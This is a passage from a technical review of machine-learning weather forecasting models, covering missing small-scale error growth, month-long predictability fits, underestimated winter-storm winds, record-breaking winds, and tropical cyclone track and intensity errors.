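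Architecture is also a poor explanation. The six models include transformers, a graph network and a diffusion model, and Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast. NeuralGCM has a physics-based solver. But all six were trained on analyses, which differ from the true atmosphere by the full uncertainty of the starting data, a thousand times the difference that Selz and Craig inserted. A network trained on such data cannot learn the effects of so small a change. At best, it can predict the average outcome for all the true states that an analysis might represent, and this average is almost the same for two nearly identical analyses. The learned part of NeuralGCM has the same target, which would explain why its solver did not help.

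In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the training data, but they argue that the cause is coarse-graining, meaning that the data leave out small scales, short times and some variables. They trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a simple physics-based model of the global atmosphere. That output includes no observations and so contains no analysis error, yet the networks still lacked the fast growth that PlaSim shows.

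Researchers used the Lorenz 96 system, equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, to test how training data affects the growth of small differences in starting conditions. They trained twelve networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, varying only which variables the training data included and the time between samples. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no fast growth. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval showed fast growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Because all the networks used the same loss, averaging from squared error cannot be the main cause of the missing fast growth in this system.

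The evidence from real weather is less clear. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. They counted a forecast as useful while its anomaly correlation, which measures how well the forecast departures from normal weather match the actual ones, stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but small differences in the starting conditions did not grow quickly. The one-hour network's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, but small differences did grow quickly, beginning at small scales, and smaller differences grew faster than larger ones.

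Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth did not necessarily occur where rain fell, and at the smallest scales the differences exceeded what the energy in ERA5 allows. Selz and Craig found similar warning signs in GraphCast. Some of the growth may also come from errors that accumulate over the one-hour network's many steps. The PlaSim and Lorenz 96 results are stronger evidence for coarse-graining as the explanation, because they show that the defect can occur without analysis error. Analysis error could still contribute in models trained on ERA5.

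The same team trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models cannot do this, because friction and mixing erase small differences as time moves forward, so small errors grow rapidly in reverse. A network similar to Pangu-Weather, trained on ERA5 with a grid of about 100 km, produced useful weather maps up to 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse training data describe a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere. This qualifies the results of Hakim and Masanam without contradicting them, because Pangu-Weather may have learned how large disturbances develop while missing the irreversible processes at small scales.

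To fix this, the training data would have to include the fast growth of tiny differences. Selz and Craig suggest training a model on ensembles of physics-based forecasts that start from tiny differences, but this would work only for differences of the size in those ensembles. Training on a very long, detailed simulation might also work, but they doubt it is practical, and the network would be learning to imitate another model.

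### Forecasts and research on predictability

The missing growth makes little difference to today's forecasts because their starting errors are too large. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors currently outweigh the butterfly effect. These errors already affect the highs and lows directly, so a forecast begins in the last of the three stages, which the learned models reproduce. Work that Selz and Craig cite suggests that growth from small scales would dominate only if the starting uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its present level. Small-scale errors may matter more when thunderstorms are widespread over North America or a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. These events sometimes precede unusually poor forecasts downstream, but Selz and Craig did not test them.

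The defect matters for estimating how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to argue that the limit is well beyond two weeks. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched ERA5 over the next 14 days. The procedure resembles training, but it uses the gradients to adjust the starting state instead of the network's weights.

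After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than forecasts from unadjusted ERA5 data, and every one had improved by at least 77 per cent. Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days. The method cannot improve real forecasts because the adjustment requires knowing the future weather. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that some starting states let a forecast follow the real atmosphere for a month.

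Vonich and Hakim interpret this to mean that the atmosphere is at least that predictable at large scales. If so, small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale ones, and their slow growth in learned models is not necessarily a defect. Several results support this view. The adjustments were about as large as typical analysis errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which other research suggests is too weak in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim also checked that the improvement did not come from smoother forecasts, and they obtained similar results with a different reanalysis.

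Alternatively, the adjusted states may improve the forecast because of how GraphCast behaves, and reveal little about the atmosphere. Differences in GraphCast double in about a day, so a change at the start can grow roughly a billionfold in 30 days. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore steer the forecast with tiny adjustments. Vonich and Hakim had to use arithmetic with twice as many digits to fit more than 14 days, because longer fits needed finer changes. In ICON, changes that small would grow quickly in every region of convection. A starting state that gives a good month-long forecast in GraphCast therefore need not have a counterpart in the real atmosphere.

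The method can also adjust 10.8 million numbers in the two starting states that GraphCast requires. A full month of six-hourly weather contains far more numbers than this, but its large scales contain fewer. Describing all waves longer than about 2,000 km takes 441 numbers per field at each time step, or about 4.7 million for GraphCast's 83 fields over 128 time steps. A close match at large scales is therefore less surprising than it first appears. This count does not prove that the fit is spurious, because the network's equations restrict which sequences it can produce.

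Vonich and Hakim tested their adjusted states in Pangu-Weather. In an earlier study of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the adjustments had improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts about as much as GraphCast's, which suggested that they were correcting the starting data. In the larger sample, however, Pangu-Weather's error fell by only 21 per cent at four days, when it benefited most, while GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

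A further experiment made the first reading harder to defend. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the ERA5 starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. They added a small correction to the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training:

W′ = W + c B A,

where W is one of 64 tables of weights, B and A are much smaller tables that the computer adjusts, and c is a fixed scaling factor. The smallest version that corrected all 64 tables had 90,112 adjustable numbers, about a quarter of one per cent of the size of the network. It reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Even a correction to a single table, with 1,536 adjustable numbers, reduced it by 71 per cent. A large improvement therefore does not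 show that the starting state was wrong, since changing the model can produce the same improvement with the starting state untouched.

Researchers adjusted the starting state and GraphCast together to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast's weights. The adjusted starting states reduced the error in 500 hPa height by 79 per cent in GraphCast and 14 per cent in Pangu-Weather without the check, and by 31 and 21 per cent with it. The results with the check are a better guide to what improved starting data might achieve, although both models learned from ERA5 and may share its biases.

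Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that month-long fits are evidence of a longer predictability limit, because they cannot separate real corrections from overfitting. In their earlier paper, they suggest trying the adjusted states in physics-based models. A model that computes thunderstorms directly would be the most demanding test, because it would restore the fast error growth that GraphCast lacks.

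## Winter storms: pressure, fronts and peak winds

The most damaging winds in a mid-latitude winter storm blow in a narrow band near its centre, at the scales where learned models lose energy. Meteorologists at the University of Reading measured how this affects forecasts, first for one destructive storm and then for about a thousand cyclones. The learned models predicted the storms' positions well and often came close on central pressure, but the peak winds they predicted were too weak.

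### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán struck northern France and southern England on 2 November 2023 and killed at least 16 people. Its central pressure had fallen by 34 hPa in 24 hours, and gusts in Brittany reached 57 metres per second. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024) forecast the storm with FourCastNet, its spherical successor (FourCastNet v2), Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. They started all four from the ECMWF operational analysis, which HRES also starts from. The models' training data ended before 2023, so it did not include Ciarán.

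The table compares forecasts started two days before the winds peaked. The physics-based forecasts come from HRES, from the system behind ERA5, and from four national or European ensemble systems.

| | Lowest pressure (hPa) | Highest 10 m wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| IFS analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 (HRES: 36) |
| Four learned models | 951–955 | 25–26 |

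The learned models forecast pressure as well as the physics-based models did, and storm tracks about as accurately. Their winds were too weak from about 30 hours into the forecast, when the real winds began to strengthen rapidly. Insurers often assume that wind damage grows with the cube of the wind speed above some threshold. Even without the threshold, a forecast of 25 metres per second instead of 34 implies only about two fifths of the damage.

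A forecast can get a storm's central pressure right and its winds wrong, because wind speed depends on how steeply the pressure changes with distance. If we ignore friction and the curvature of the flow, a change of 5 hPa over 100 km at 50°N balances a wind of about 36 metres per second, while the same change over 140 km balances a wind of about 26 metres per second.

Charlton-Perez and colleagues looked for this loss of sharpness in forecasts started a day later, 24 hours before the storm's peak. All four models put the storm in the right place beneath the jet stream, which was driving its growth, and reproduced the hooked wedge of warm air between its fronts. But none had a sharp enough bent-back front, the part of the warm front that wraps around the western side of the low. The narrow strip of strongly rotating air along this front in ERA5 and HRES was broader and weaker in the learned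 models. About 1.5 km up, peak winds were 48 to 50 metres per second in ERA5 and HRES. They were 4 to 6 metres per second lower in GraphCast and FourCastNet, and 6 to 8 lower in Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2.

Charlton-Perez and colleagues also tested whether the learned models' winds were weak because they did not fit the pressure field. They calculated the gradient wind, which adds the effect of curved flow to geostrophic balance. The learned models' height fields were unphysically rough at the smallest scales, so the researchers had to smooth all the fields first. After smoothing, the models' winds departed from the gradient wind in much the same way in the learned and physics-based models. The researchers found no evidence of a failure of balance, and suspect that the learned models' height fields were not steep or curved enough. The test cannot confirm this, because the smoothing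 also removes the steepest slopes. The strongest gradient winds did not clearly differ between the two kinds of model.

### A thousand cyclones in one winter

One storm cannot show whether the models generally forecast winds that are too weak. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) examined 1,008 cyclones from the winter of October 2023 to March 2024. They ran a ten-day forecast from each of the 183 days with seven learned models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet v2, FuXi, Aurora, ECMWF's AIFS and FengWu.

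Dacre and colleagues compared storms instead of grid points. A computer program smooths the wind to about 2.8 degrees, so that fine detail does not affect which storms it finds, and then locates centres of rotation about 1.5 km up. It joins centres six hours apart into tracks and discards any that last less than two days or stay in the tropics. A forecast storm counts as a match for a real one if the two stay within 4 degrees of each other for the first 24 hours of the forecast track. For each match, they separately measured the distance between the two centres, the lowest pressure within 5 degrees of each centre, and the highest 10 m wind within 6 degrees. This avoids the double penalty for slightly misplaced storms and does not reward blurring.

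The models matched between 63 and 71 per cent of the real storms, compared with 70 per cent for the IFS. Most had position errors indistinguishable from those of the IFS, but AIFS and FuXi had smaller errors between days four and eight. FengWu, Aurora and FuXi moved storms too slowly from day four.

The intensity forecasts were worse. All seven models had wind errors of 2 to 3 metres per second from six hours into the forecast, mostly because their winds were too weak. The table gives results for later in the forecast, measured against the IFS analysis.

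| | Average error in peak wind, day 10 | Central pressure too high by, day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 3–4 m/s, with no bias | Near zero to day 8 |
| Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS, FourCastNet v2 | 4–5 m/s | Less than 5 hPa |
| FengWu, Aurora | About 10 m/s | About 10 hPa |
| FuXi | Error doubles at day 5 | About 10 hPa |

The day-ten figures are less certain than the early ones because the number of matched storms falls from over 3,000 on day two to fewer than 500 by day seven, counting a storm once for each forecast that includes it. The early comparison is slightly unfair to the learned models, which started from ERA5, while the IFS started from its own finer analysis. But even when compared with ERA5, the better models' peak winds were 1 to 1.5 metres per second too low.

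The learned models' underestimate of Ciarán's winds was therefore typical, but their accurate forecast of its central pressure was better than average, since they generally made cyclones too shallow. Errors were larger when winds exceeded 21 metres per second, a strong gale. Dacre and colleagues concluded that forecasters should not use these models to issue wind warnings.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They also found that learned models are mostly better at locating weather systems, while physics-based models tend to be better at estimating an event's intensity. ECMWF has found the same weakness in newer learned models. In *Severe storms in the age of machine learning*, Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson (2026) studied two storms from 2025, Amy and Éowyn, using the single-forecast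 and ensemble versions of AIFS. Both versions predicted the tracks and fronts well but underestimated the peak winds. Over Ireland, their winds 1.5 km up weakened near Éowyn's centre, which did not happen in the IFS or in the analysis, although their central pressures were only about 4 hPa too high.

### Heat released by condensation

Many winter storms deepen quickly because water vapour condenses in their rising air and releases heat. Learned models have no equation for this process, so it is a plausible source of their errors. Yu, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecast biases of extratropical cyclones classified by their diabatic heating intensity*, using 12-hour forecasts from the IFS and AIFS. They examined winter cyclones over the North Atlantic, North Pacific and Southern Ocean at the moment of fastest deepening. For each ocean, they averaged the forecast errors on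 a map centred on the storm, separately for cyclones with strong heating and those with weak heating.

The IFS and AIFS both had larger errors for storms with strong heating. In the IFS, these storms were too shallow over a wide area. The air was too warm at 850 hPa and too cold at 500 hPa, which suggests that the model did not carry the heating high enough. AIFS had a similar but weaker pattern of temperature errors. Its average errors were smaller partly because errors of opposite sign in different storms cancelled out.

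Heating alone does not explain the weak winds, however. AIFS underestimated the 10 m wind near the centre in both groups, though by more when heating was strong. Its winds were also less accurate than the IFS's, even though its average pressure error was smaller. Yu and colleagues split the 10 m wind into its geostrophic and ageostrophic parts and found that AIFS had a realistic geostrophic wind but often too little ageostrophic wind. Higher up, the ratio of the two parts differed little between the models. Yu and colleagues suspect that AIFS does not represent the effects of surface friction properly.

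Friction slows the wind near the ground and turns it across the isobars towards low pressure. For example, if the geostrophic wind is 20 metres per second and friction leaves an actual wind of 12 along the isobars and 8 across them, the total wind is √(12² + 8²) = 14.4 and the ageostrophic part is √((20 − 12)² + 8²) = 11.3. If the flow across the isobars falls to 4, the total drops to 12.6 and the ageostrophic part to 8.9, with no change in the pressure field. Too little flow across the isobars would therefore fit both of AIFS's errors. This flow draws air together at the centre of the low, so a shortage would also resemble the weak convergence that Bonavita found in Pangu-Weather. The link is tentative because Yu and colleagues averaged the two parts of the wind over a radius of 750 km, while the largest wind errors were near the centre.

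### Record-breaking winds

Learned models might also underestimate a storm because nothing so strong occurred in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this for heat, cold and wind. They defined a wind record separately for each land grid cell and calendar month, as the highest 10 m wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. A new record is any later value above that threshold, so one storm can set many records in neighbouring cells. ERA5 contains 53,345 of them for 2020, from all kinds of weather. (Zhang and colleagues left out the sea and Antarctica.)

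Over all days in 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time. For record-breaking winds, however, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their strength, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the wind broke the record. HRES had only a mild tendency to underestimate. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the learned models' forecasts have a soft upper limit near the strongest values in their training data.

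Choosing cases by their outcome complicates this inference. Split the wind's departure from normal, y, into m + e as for the waves in a spectrum, so that the ideal average forecast is again the predictable part, m. If both parts follow normal distributions and r is the predictable share of the variance, then in cases where the observed departure was y, the average forecast is

E[m | y] = r y,

and the average shortfall is (1 − r) y. With r = 0.8, winds that turned out 10 metres per second above normal had an average forecast of 8 above, and winds 15 above normal had a forecast of 12. The shortfall grows from 2 to 3 without any upper limit in the model. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, raise this objection, and conclude that the growing shortfall does not show a failure to extrapolate.

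The objection does not explain why HRES did better. A realistic single forecast represents the unpredictable part of the wind with random variation that is independent of the actual weather. This variation averages zero, so the forecast also falls short by (1 − r) y on average, and its squared error is larger than that of an ideal average forecast. If HRES has a smaller shortfall, either it predicts more of the wind's variation than the learned models do, it produces strong winds too readily, or the learned models forecast weaker winds than an ideal average would.

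In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora for 2022, starting and checking every model with the same analyses. (Co-author Zhongwei Zhang also led the original study of records.) HRES again did best when they scored only the observed records. They then replaced each forecast value with the range of outcomes that had followed similar values, which removes any consistent tendency to be too weak or too strong. HRES remained best at short lead times but lost its consistent advantage at longer ones. Most of the difference between the models therefore came from errors in the forecast values that a forecaster could correct from past experience. At short range, HRES forecasts also seem to contain more information about which winds will break records.

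That lead may depend on the resolution of the test. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), made the same kind of correction for 2020 forecasts on a 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the reference. GraphCast then beat HRES on wind records at all lead times. A grid that coarse cannot represent a narrow band of strong wind, so the test removes much of the detail in which HRES has the advantage.

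The choice of reference data also affects what counts as a record. When Zhang and colleagues used the HRES analysis instead of ERA5 but kept the ERA5 thresholds, the number of wind records for 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235. They suggest that the finer grid caused the increase. A model that reproduced ERA5's winds perfectly would miss many of these extra records even if it had no trouble extrapolating. The version of GraphCast in this test had received extra training on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, but still did worse than HRES, so a lack of comparable winds in the training data cannot fully explain its weaker performance.

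Learned ensembles appear to forecast record-breaking weather better, though this is less clear for wind. *Beyond the record* compares four of them with the IFS ensemble for 2022, also on a 1.5-degree grid. The learned ensembles scored better for record heat and cold at almost every lead time, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found them better for heat. For wind, their advantage shrank at longer lead times and when winds broke the old record by more.

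### Why the peak winds are weak

Smoothing by the loss function, smooth training data and a coarse grid could each weaken a storm's peak winds. They should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| Smoothing by the loss function | Winds weaker than ERA5's, and stronger winds when only the loss changes |
| Smooth training data | Winds as strong as ERA5's but weaker than those in finer analyses |
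| Coarse grid | Weak winds in physics-based models on a similar grid too |

For Storm Ciarán, the learned models' peak winds were 4 to 5 metres per second weaker than ERA5's, which were 4 metres per second weaker than those in the IFS analysis. Similarly, for the cyclones Dacre and colleagues studied, roughly half of the early shortfall remains when the forecasts are compared with ERA5. About half of the weakness therefore arises in the learned models themselves. Charlton-Perez and colleagues reached the same conclusion using forecasts from the physics-based system behind ERA5. Those forecasts did not make Ciarán's winds too weak, even though their grid was similarly coarse.

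The loss function is the most likely source of that half. At day five, FuXi switches to a network that its developers tuned for forecasts of five to ten days. The grid and the source of the training data stay the same, but the average outcome at that range is smoother, and the error in peak wind doubles at the switch. In *FastNet* (2025), changing only the loss in the last stage of training gave stronger and more accurate peak winds in a hurricane.

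Models trained for ensembles also produced stronger winds than models trained for single forecasts, but other differences affected these comparisons. For Storm Amy, the ensemble version of AIFS gave peak winds of about 27 metres per second, stronger than those of the single-forecast version, but it also placed the low more accurately. Its wind and pressure fields were noisier too. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that the ensemble model FourCastNet 3 kept North Atlantic cyclones at ERA5 strength 6 to 18 months into a simulation, while Aurora, AIFS and the spherical FourCastNet produced fewer cyclones with weaker winds. However, FourCastNet 3 ran with an added correction, so its training was only part of the reason.

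Forecast winds are already about 1 metre per second too weak after six hours. Little of a large storm is unpredictable that early, so the smoothing of unpredictable detail does not easily explain the error. GraphCast uses a single network trained on forecasts of up to three days, which may smooth the first step more than necessary. Poor treatment of surface friction, as in AIFS, could also contribute.

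The gap between ERA5 and the finer analyses comes from both the grid and the way ECMWF produced the data. Physics-based models with grids of 20 to 27 km forecast peak winds of 30 to 40 metres per second for Ciarán, so a grid only slightly finer than ERA5's can represent stronger winds than those in ERA5. Yu, Spensberger and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct bias structures for extratropical cyclones with strong or weak diabatic heating*, found that ERA5's 12-hour forecasts often had stronger winds on the cold side of a storm than the finished reanalysis. They suggest the forecasts may be closer to the truth, because ERA5's data assimilation makes its corrections on a coarser grid and smooths sharp changes in wind. Better training data may not be enough, since AIFS had extra training on operational analyses and its winds are still too weak.

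Grid spacing matters most for the smallest features. A sting jet is a stream of air that descends from the tip of a storm's cloud head. It produces a patch of violent wind perhaps 50 to 100 km across, which is only two to four cells of a 0.25-degree grid. Mountains and coasts cause similar problems. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that GraphCast, FourCastNet 3 and HRES all badly underestimated strong winds at weather stations. HRES was the worst, but the comparison used a 0.25-degree version of its output, which discards much of its detail.

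A finer grid does not guarantee that a model will forecast strong winds either. Messori and colleagues note that Bris missed the strongest winds near the centre of windstorm Poly despite its 2.5 km grid. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a Storm Amy experiment that ran the IFS while pulling its large-scale flow towards the AIFS forecast. Nearly five days ahead, AIFS alone underestimated the strongest winds over western Scotland, but the combined model did not.

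## Tropical cyclones: track and intensity

Forecasts of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, cover a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its strongest sustained wind near the surface). Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet forecast tracks about as well as the best physics-based models, but they almost always make the storms too weak. Some newer learned systems also forecast intensity accurately, but they produce it separately from the wind map, so the storm on the map can still be too weak.

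### Why a weak storm can follow the right track

A tropical cyclone's track depends on the winds of the surrounding highs and troughs, which are often more than a thousand kilometres across, while its intensity depends on a much smaller core. In a typical storm, the strongest winds blow about 40 km from the centre, and the circle they enclose covers only about six cells of a 0.25-degree grid.

A storm that is too weak can still move correctly. A cyclone is a concentration of vorticity ζ, and to a first approximation the surrounding wind (u, v) moves it by advection:

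∂ζ/∂t = −(u ∂ζ/∂x + v ∂ζ/∂y).

If a model halves the storm's vorticity everywhere, both sides of the equation halve, and the storm moves in the same direction at the same speed. The storm's own circulation adds a slow drift towards the pole that depends on its strength and size, but this drift is usually a smaller part of its motion.

Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2025), in *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics*, examined vorticity advection in forecasts of 50 storms from 2022, ten from each of five ocean regions. They ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and the spherical version of FourCastNet. The learned models' average track error after four days was below 200 km, generally smaller than that of three physics-based models. Around the storms at their peak, all four learned models had a realistic pattern of vorticity advection, but it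 was weaker than in ERA5. Two of the three physics-based models also had weak advection.

The learned models also reproduced the warm core (the column of heated air that keeps the pressure at the centre low) and the inflow near the surface, but both were too weak. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how these variables depend on each other, since they are all too weak together. But smoothing an ERA5 storm would also weaken them together, so the result is better evidence that the models produce realistic patterns than that they have learned the physics.

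*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes an exception to the learned models' generally good track forecasts. Sudden turns tend to happen when the steering winds are weak or changing, so a small error in those winds can send the forecast storm the wrong way.

### Errors in the 2023 season

DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested the early learned models with the procedure the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses for its own forecasts. They ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and both versions of FourCastNet for every northern-hemisphere tropical cyclone from May to November 2023, producing more than 1,200 forecasts. They started the models from the analyses of the US physics-based model, GFS, and compared the results with the "best track", specialists'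 final estimate of each storm's position and strength.

The original FourCastNet's track errors were similar to GFS's. The other three learned models did about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, which was better than GFS. At five days, the learned models' average error was about 300 km. GraphCast had the smallest errors from day four onwards, up to 13 per cent below ECMWF's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding all four learned models to a standard average of physics-based forecasts reduced its five-day track error by 11 per cent. NHC's five-day forecasts had taken more than five years to improve by that much.

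The average error of the intensity forecasts grew quickly and levelled off after three days at about 21 metres per second. The average bias was almost as large, so nearly every forecast was too weak. DeMaria and colleagues excluded three forecasts by the original FourCastNet that were too strong, with winds above 250 metres per second. Even after an adjustment to match each storm's observed strength at the start, the learned models did worse than a simple statistical forecast based on past storms and the current trend.

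Part of the error comes from how meteorologists define intensity. Best tracks record a one-minute average wind at the storm's strongest point. *TC-Next* (2026), a paper on another cyclone forecasting model, notes that this differs from the highest wind on a grid. ERA5's storms are also too weak. But neither problem explains why the learned models' forecasts got worse with time. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts started about 10 metres per second too weak and stayed roughly that far off, while the learned models' bias passed that level within 12 hours and kept growing for about three days.

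DeMaria and colleagues tested whether the double penalty could account for this growth. They used an idealised storm in which the wind V at distance r from the centre is

V = V_m (r / r_m) for r ≤ r_m,

V = V_m (r_m / r)^0.5 for r > r_m,

where V_m is the strongest wind and r_m its distance from the centre. They started with 27 metres per second at 40 km. They then moved the storm by 15 km, the amount by which the learned models' track error grows in six hours, and found the V_m and r_m that minimised the squared difference between the original and displaced wind fields. Repeating this 28 times gave the equivalent of a seven-day forecast.

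The idealised storm weakened and then levelled off at about the same strength as the storms in the learned models. By day five, its strongest winds were about twice as far from the centre as at the start. This widening would explain the levelling off, because a 15 km shift is more than a third of a 40 km radius but less than a fifth of an 80 km one. Storms in the real forecasts weakened faster than the idealised storm in the first 12 hours, which DeMaria and colleagues attribute partly to training on ERA5. Their calculation shows that position errors could cause roughly the observed weakening, but not that they do cause it in the networks.

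Forecasts of Hurricanes Dora and Lee support the explanation. The storms' real winds stayed nearly constant for a day, but in Pangu-Weather's forecasts the core winds fell quickly and the ring of strongest wind moved outwards. The starting data seem to matter less. In the published version of the study, DeMaria and colleagues report that starting the learned models from ECMWF's analyses improved their track forecasts significantly but their intensity forecasts barely.

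### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The strongest cyclones are rare, so a learned model's training data may contain few or none. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it contains none. They retrained the original FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 with different storms removed, training five networks on each version of the data. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which they treat as Category 5, the highest class of hurricane.

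| Training data | What they removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random 25% of the data, but no strong storms | About the same as with full data |
| No strong storms | All times with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5), also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
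| No strong storms in one ocean | The same, but only for the western Pacific or the North Atlantic | Many storms in that ocean fell well below 970 hPa |

The networks trained without strong storms forecast tracks and everyday global weather as well as the others. When a forecast began after a storm had already deepened below 988 hPa, they weakened the storm towards the pressures in their training data. This error is dangerous because the forecast gives no sign that a much stronger storm is possible.

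The experiment avoids the selection problem in Zhang and colleagues' study of record-breaking winds because every network forecast the same strong storms. The random removal also rules out a simple shortage of data, so the missing strong storms must be the cause.

The results are more encouraging when strong storms are left out of the training data for only one ocean. A network trained without strong Atlantic hurricanes could still forecast them, apparently because it had learned from typhoons. Training data without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude lows below 988 hPa, but these did not help. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts and have a different wind pattern.

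Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet. They also removed three whole categories of storm from its training data, which leaves a much wider gap than that between the strongest storm on record and a slightly stronger one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that a model that generates artificial rainstorms, trained without the longest and most intense storms, still produced many like them. That model does not forecast real storms from a starting state, so its success does not contradict the FourCastNet result, but it suggests that the limit may not apply to every kind of learned model.

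### Wind and pressure inside the storm

Near the centre of a cyclone, the wind should follow gradient wind balance, which Charlton-Perez and colleagues also tested in Storm Ciarán:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface and V the wind around the centre. The first term on the right is the effect of the curved path. For a wind of 50 metres per second 40 km from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, it is 25 times as large as the second term, which represents the Earth's rotation.

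Sun and colleagues checked this balance about 5.5 km up. In ERA5 it held at all distances from the centre. In FourCastNet's forecasts it failed within about 200 km, where the pressure pattern implied a ring of strongest wind farther out than in the actual winds. The failure was about equally bad in networks trained with and without strong storms. Poor balance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the networks trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms, and enforcing the balance might not help.

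Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues at Rice University found similar faults in newer forecasts. They ran Pangu-Weather and Aurora for roughly 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific, all outside the models' training periods, and compared the results with ERA5. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, both models reproduced the tracks and landfall positions well. Aurora's intensities were also close to ERA5's, but Pangu-Weather made the strongest storms too weak.

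Both models still departed notably from gradient wind balance, particularly near the centre, and made the inner core too large, especially in stronger storms. Aurora's core was therefore unrealistic even though its intensities were better. A core that is too large misplaces the damaging winds, which affects estimates of damage and storm surge (the sea water that a storm drives ashore).

Models with similar average errors can differ in how realistically they represent a storm's structure. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a set of tests for the structure of extreme weather, compares Pangu-Weather and GraphCast for Typhoon Meari in 2022. Their average errors differed by less than half a per cent, but Pangu-Weather scored 39 for physical structure and GraphCast 29. For Typhoon Shanshan in 2024, Aurora scored 42 and Pangu-Weather 28, although Aurora's average errors were only 2.5 per cent lower. Results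 from two storms are not enough to rank the models.

Learned models can also get a cyclone's vertical structure wrong. Two physics-based models gave Typhoon Khanun a clear warm core centred near 250 hPa, about 10 km up. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* reports that Pangu-Weather's warm core was weaker and lower, and that its rising air was too weak even though it forecast the low pressure. This matches what Bonavita found for Hurricane Lee.

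### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's cyclone model had its first live season in 2025 and performed far better than the 2023 models. According to the National Hurricane Center's (NHC's) review of the season, as summarised by CIRA at Colorado State University, the model beat most other forecasting aids in the North Atlantic on both track and intensity. It also helped NHC predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* gives the forecasters' average five-day track error for Melissa as about 185 km, half the usual figure. It credits learned ensembles and better regional hurricane models with giving forecasters the confidence to predict stronger storms.

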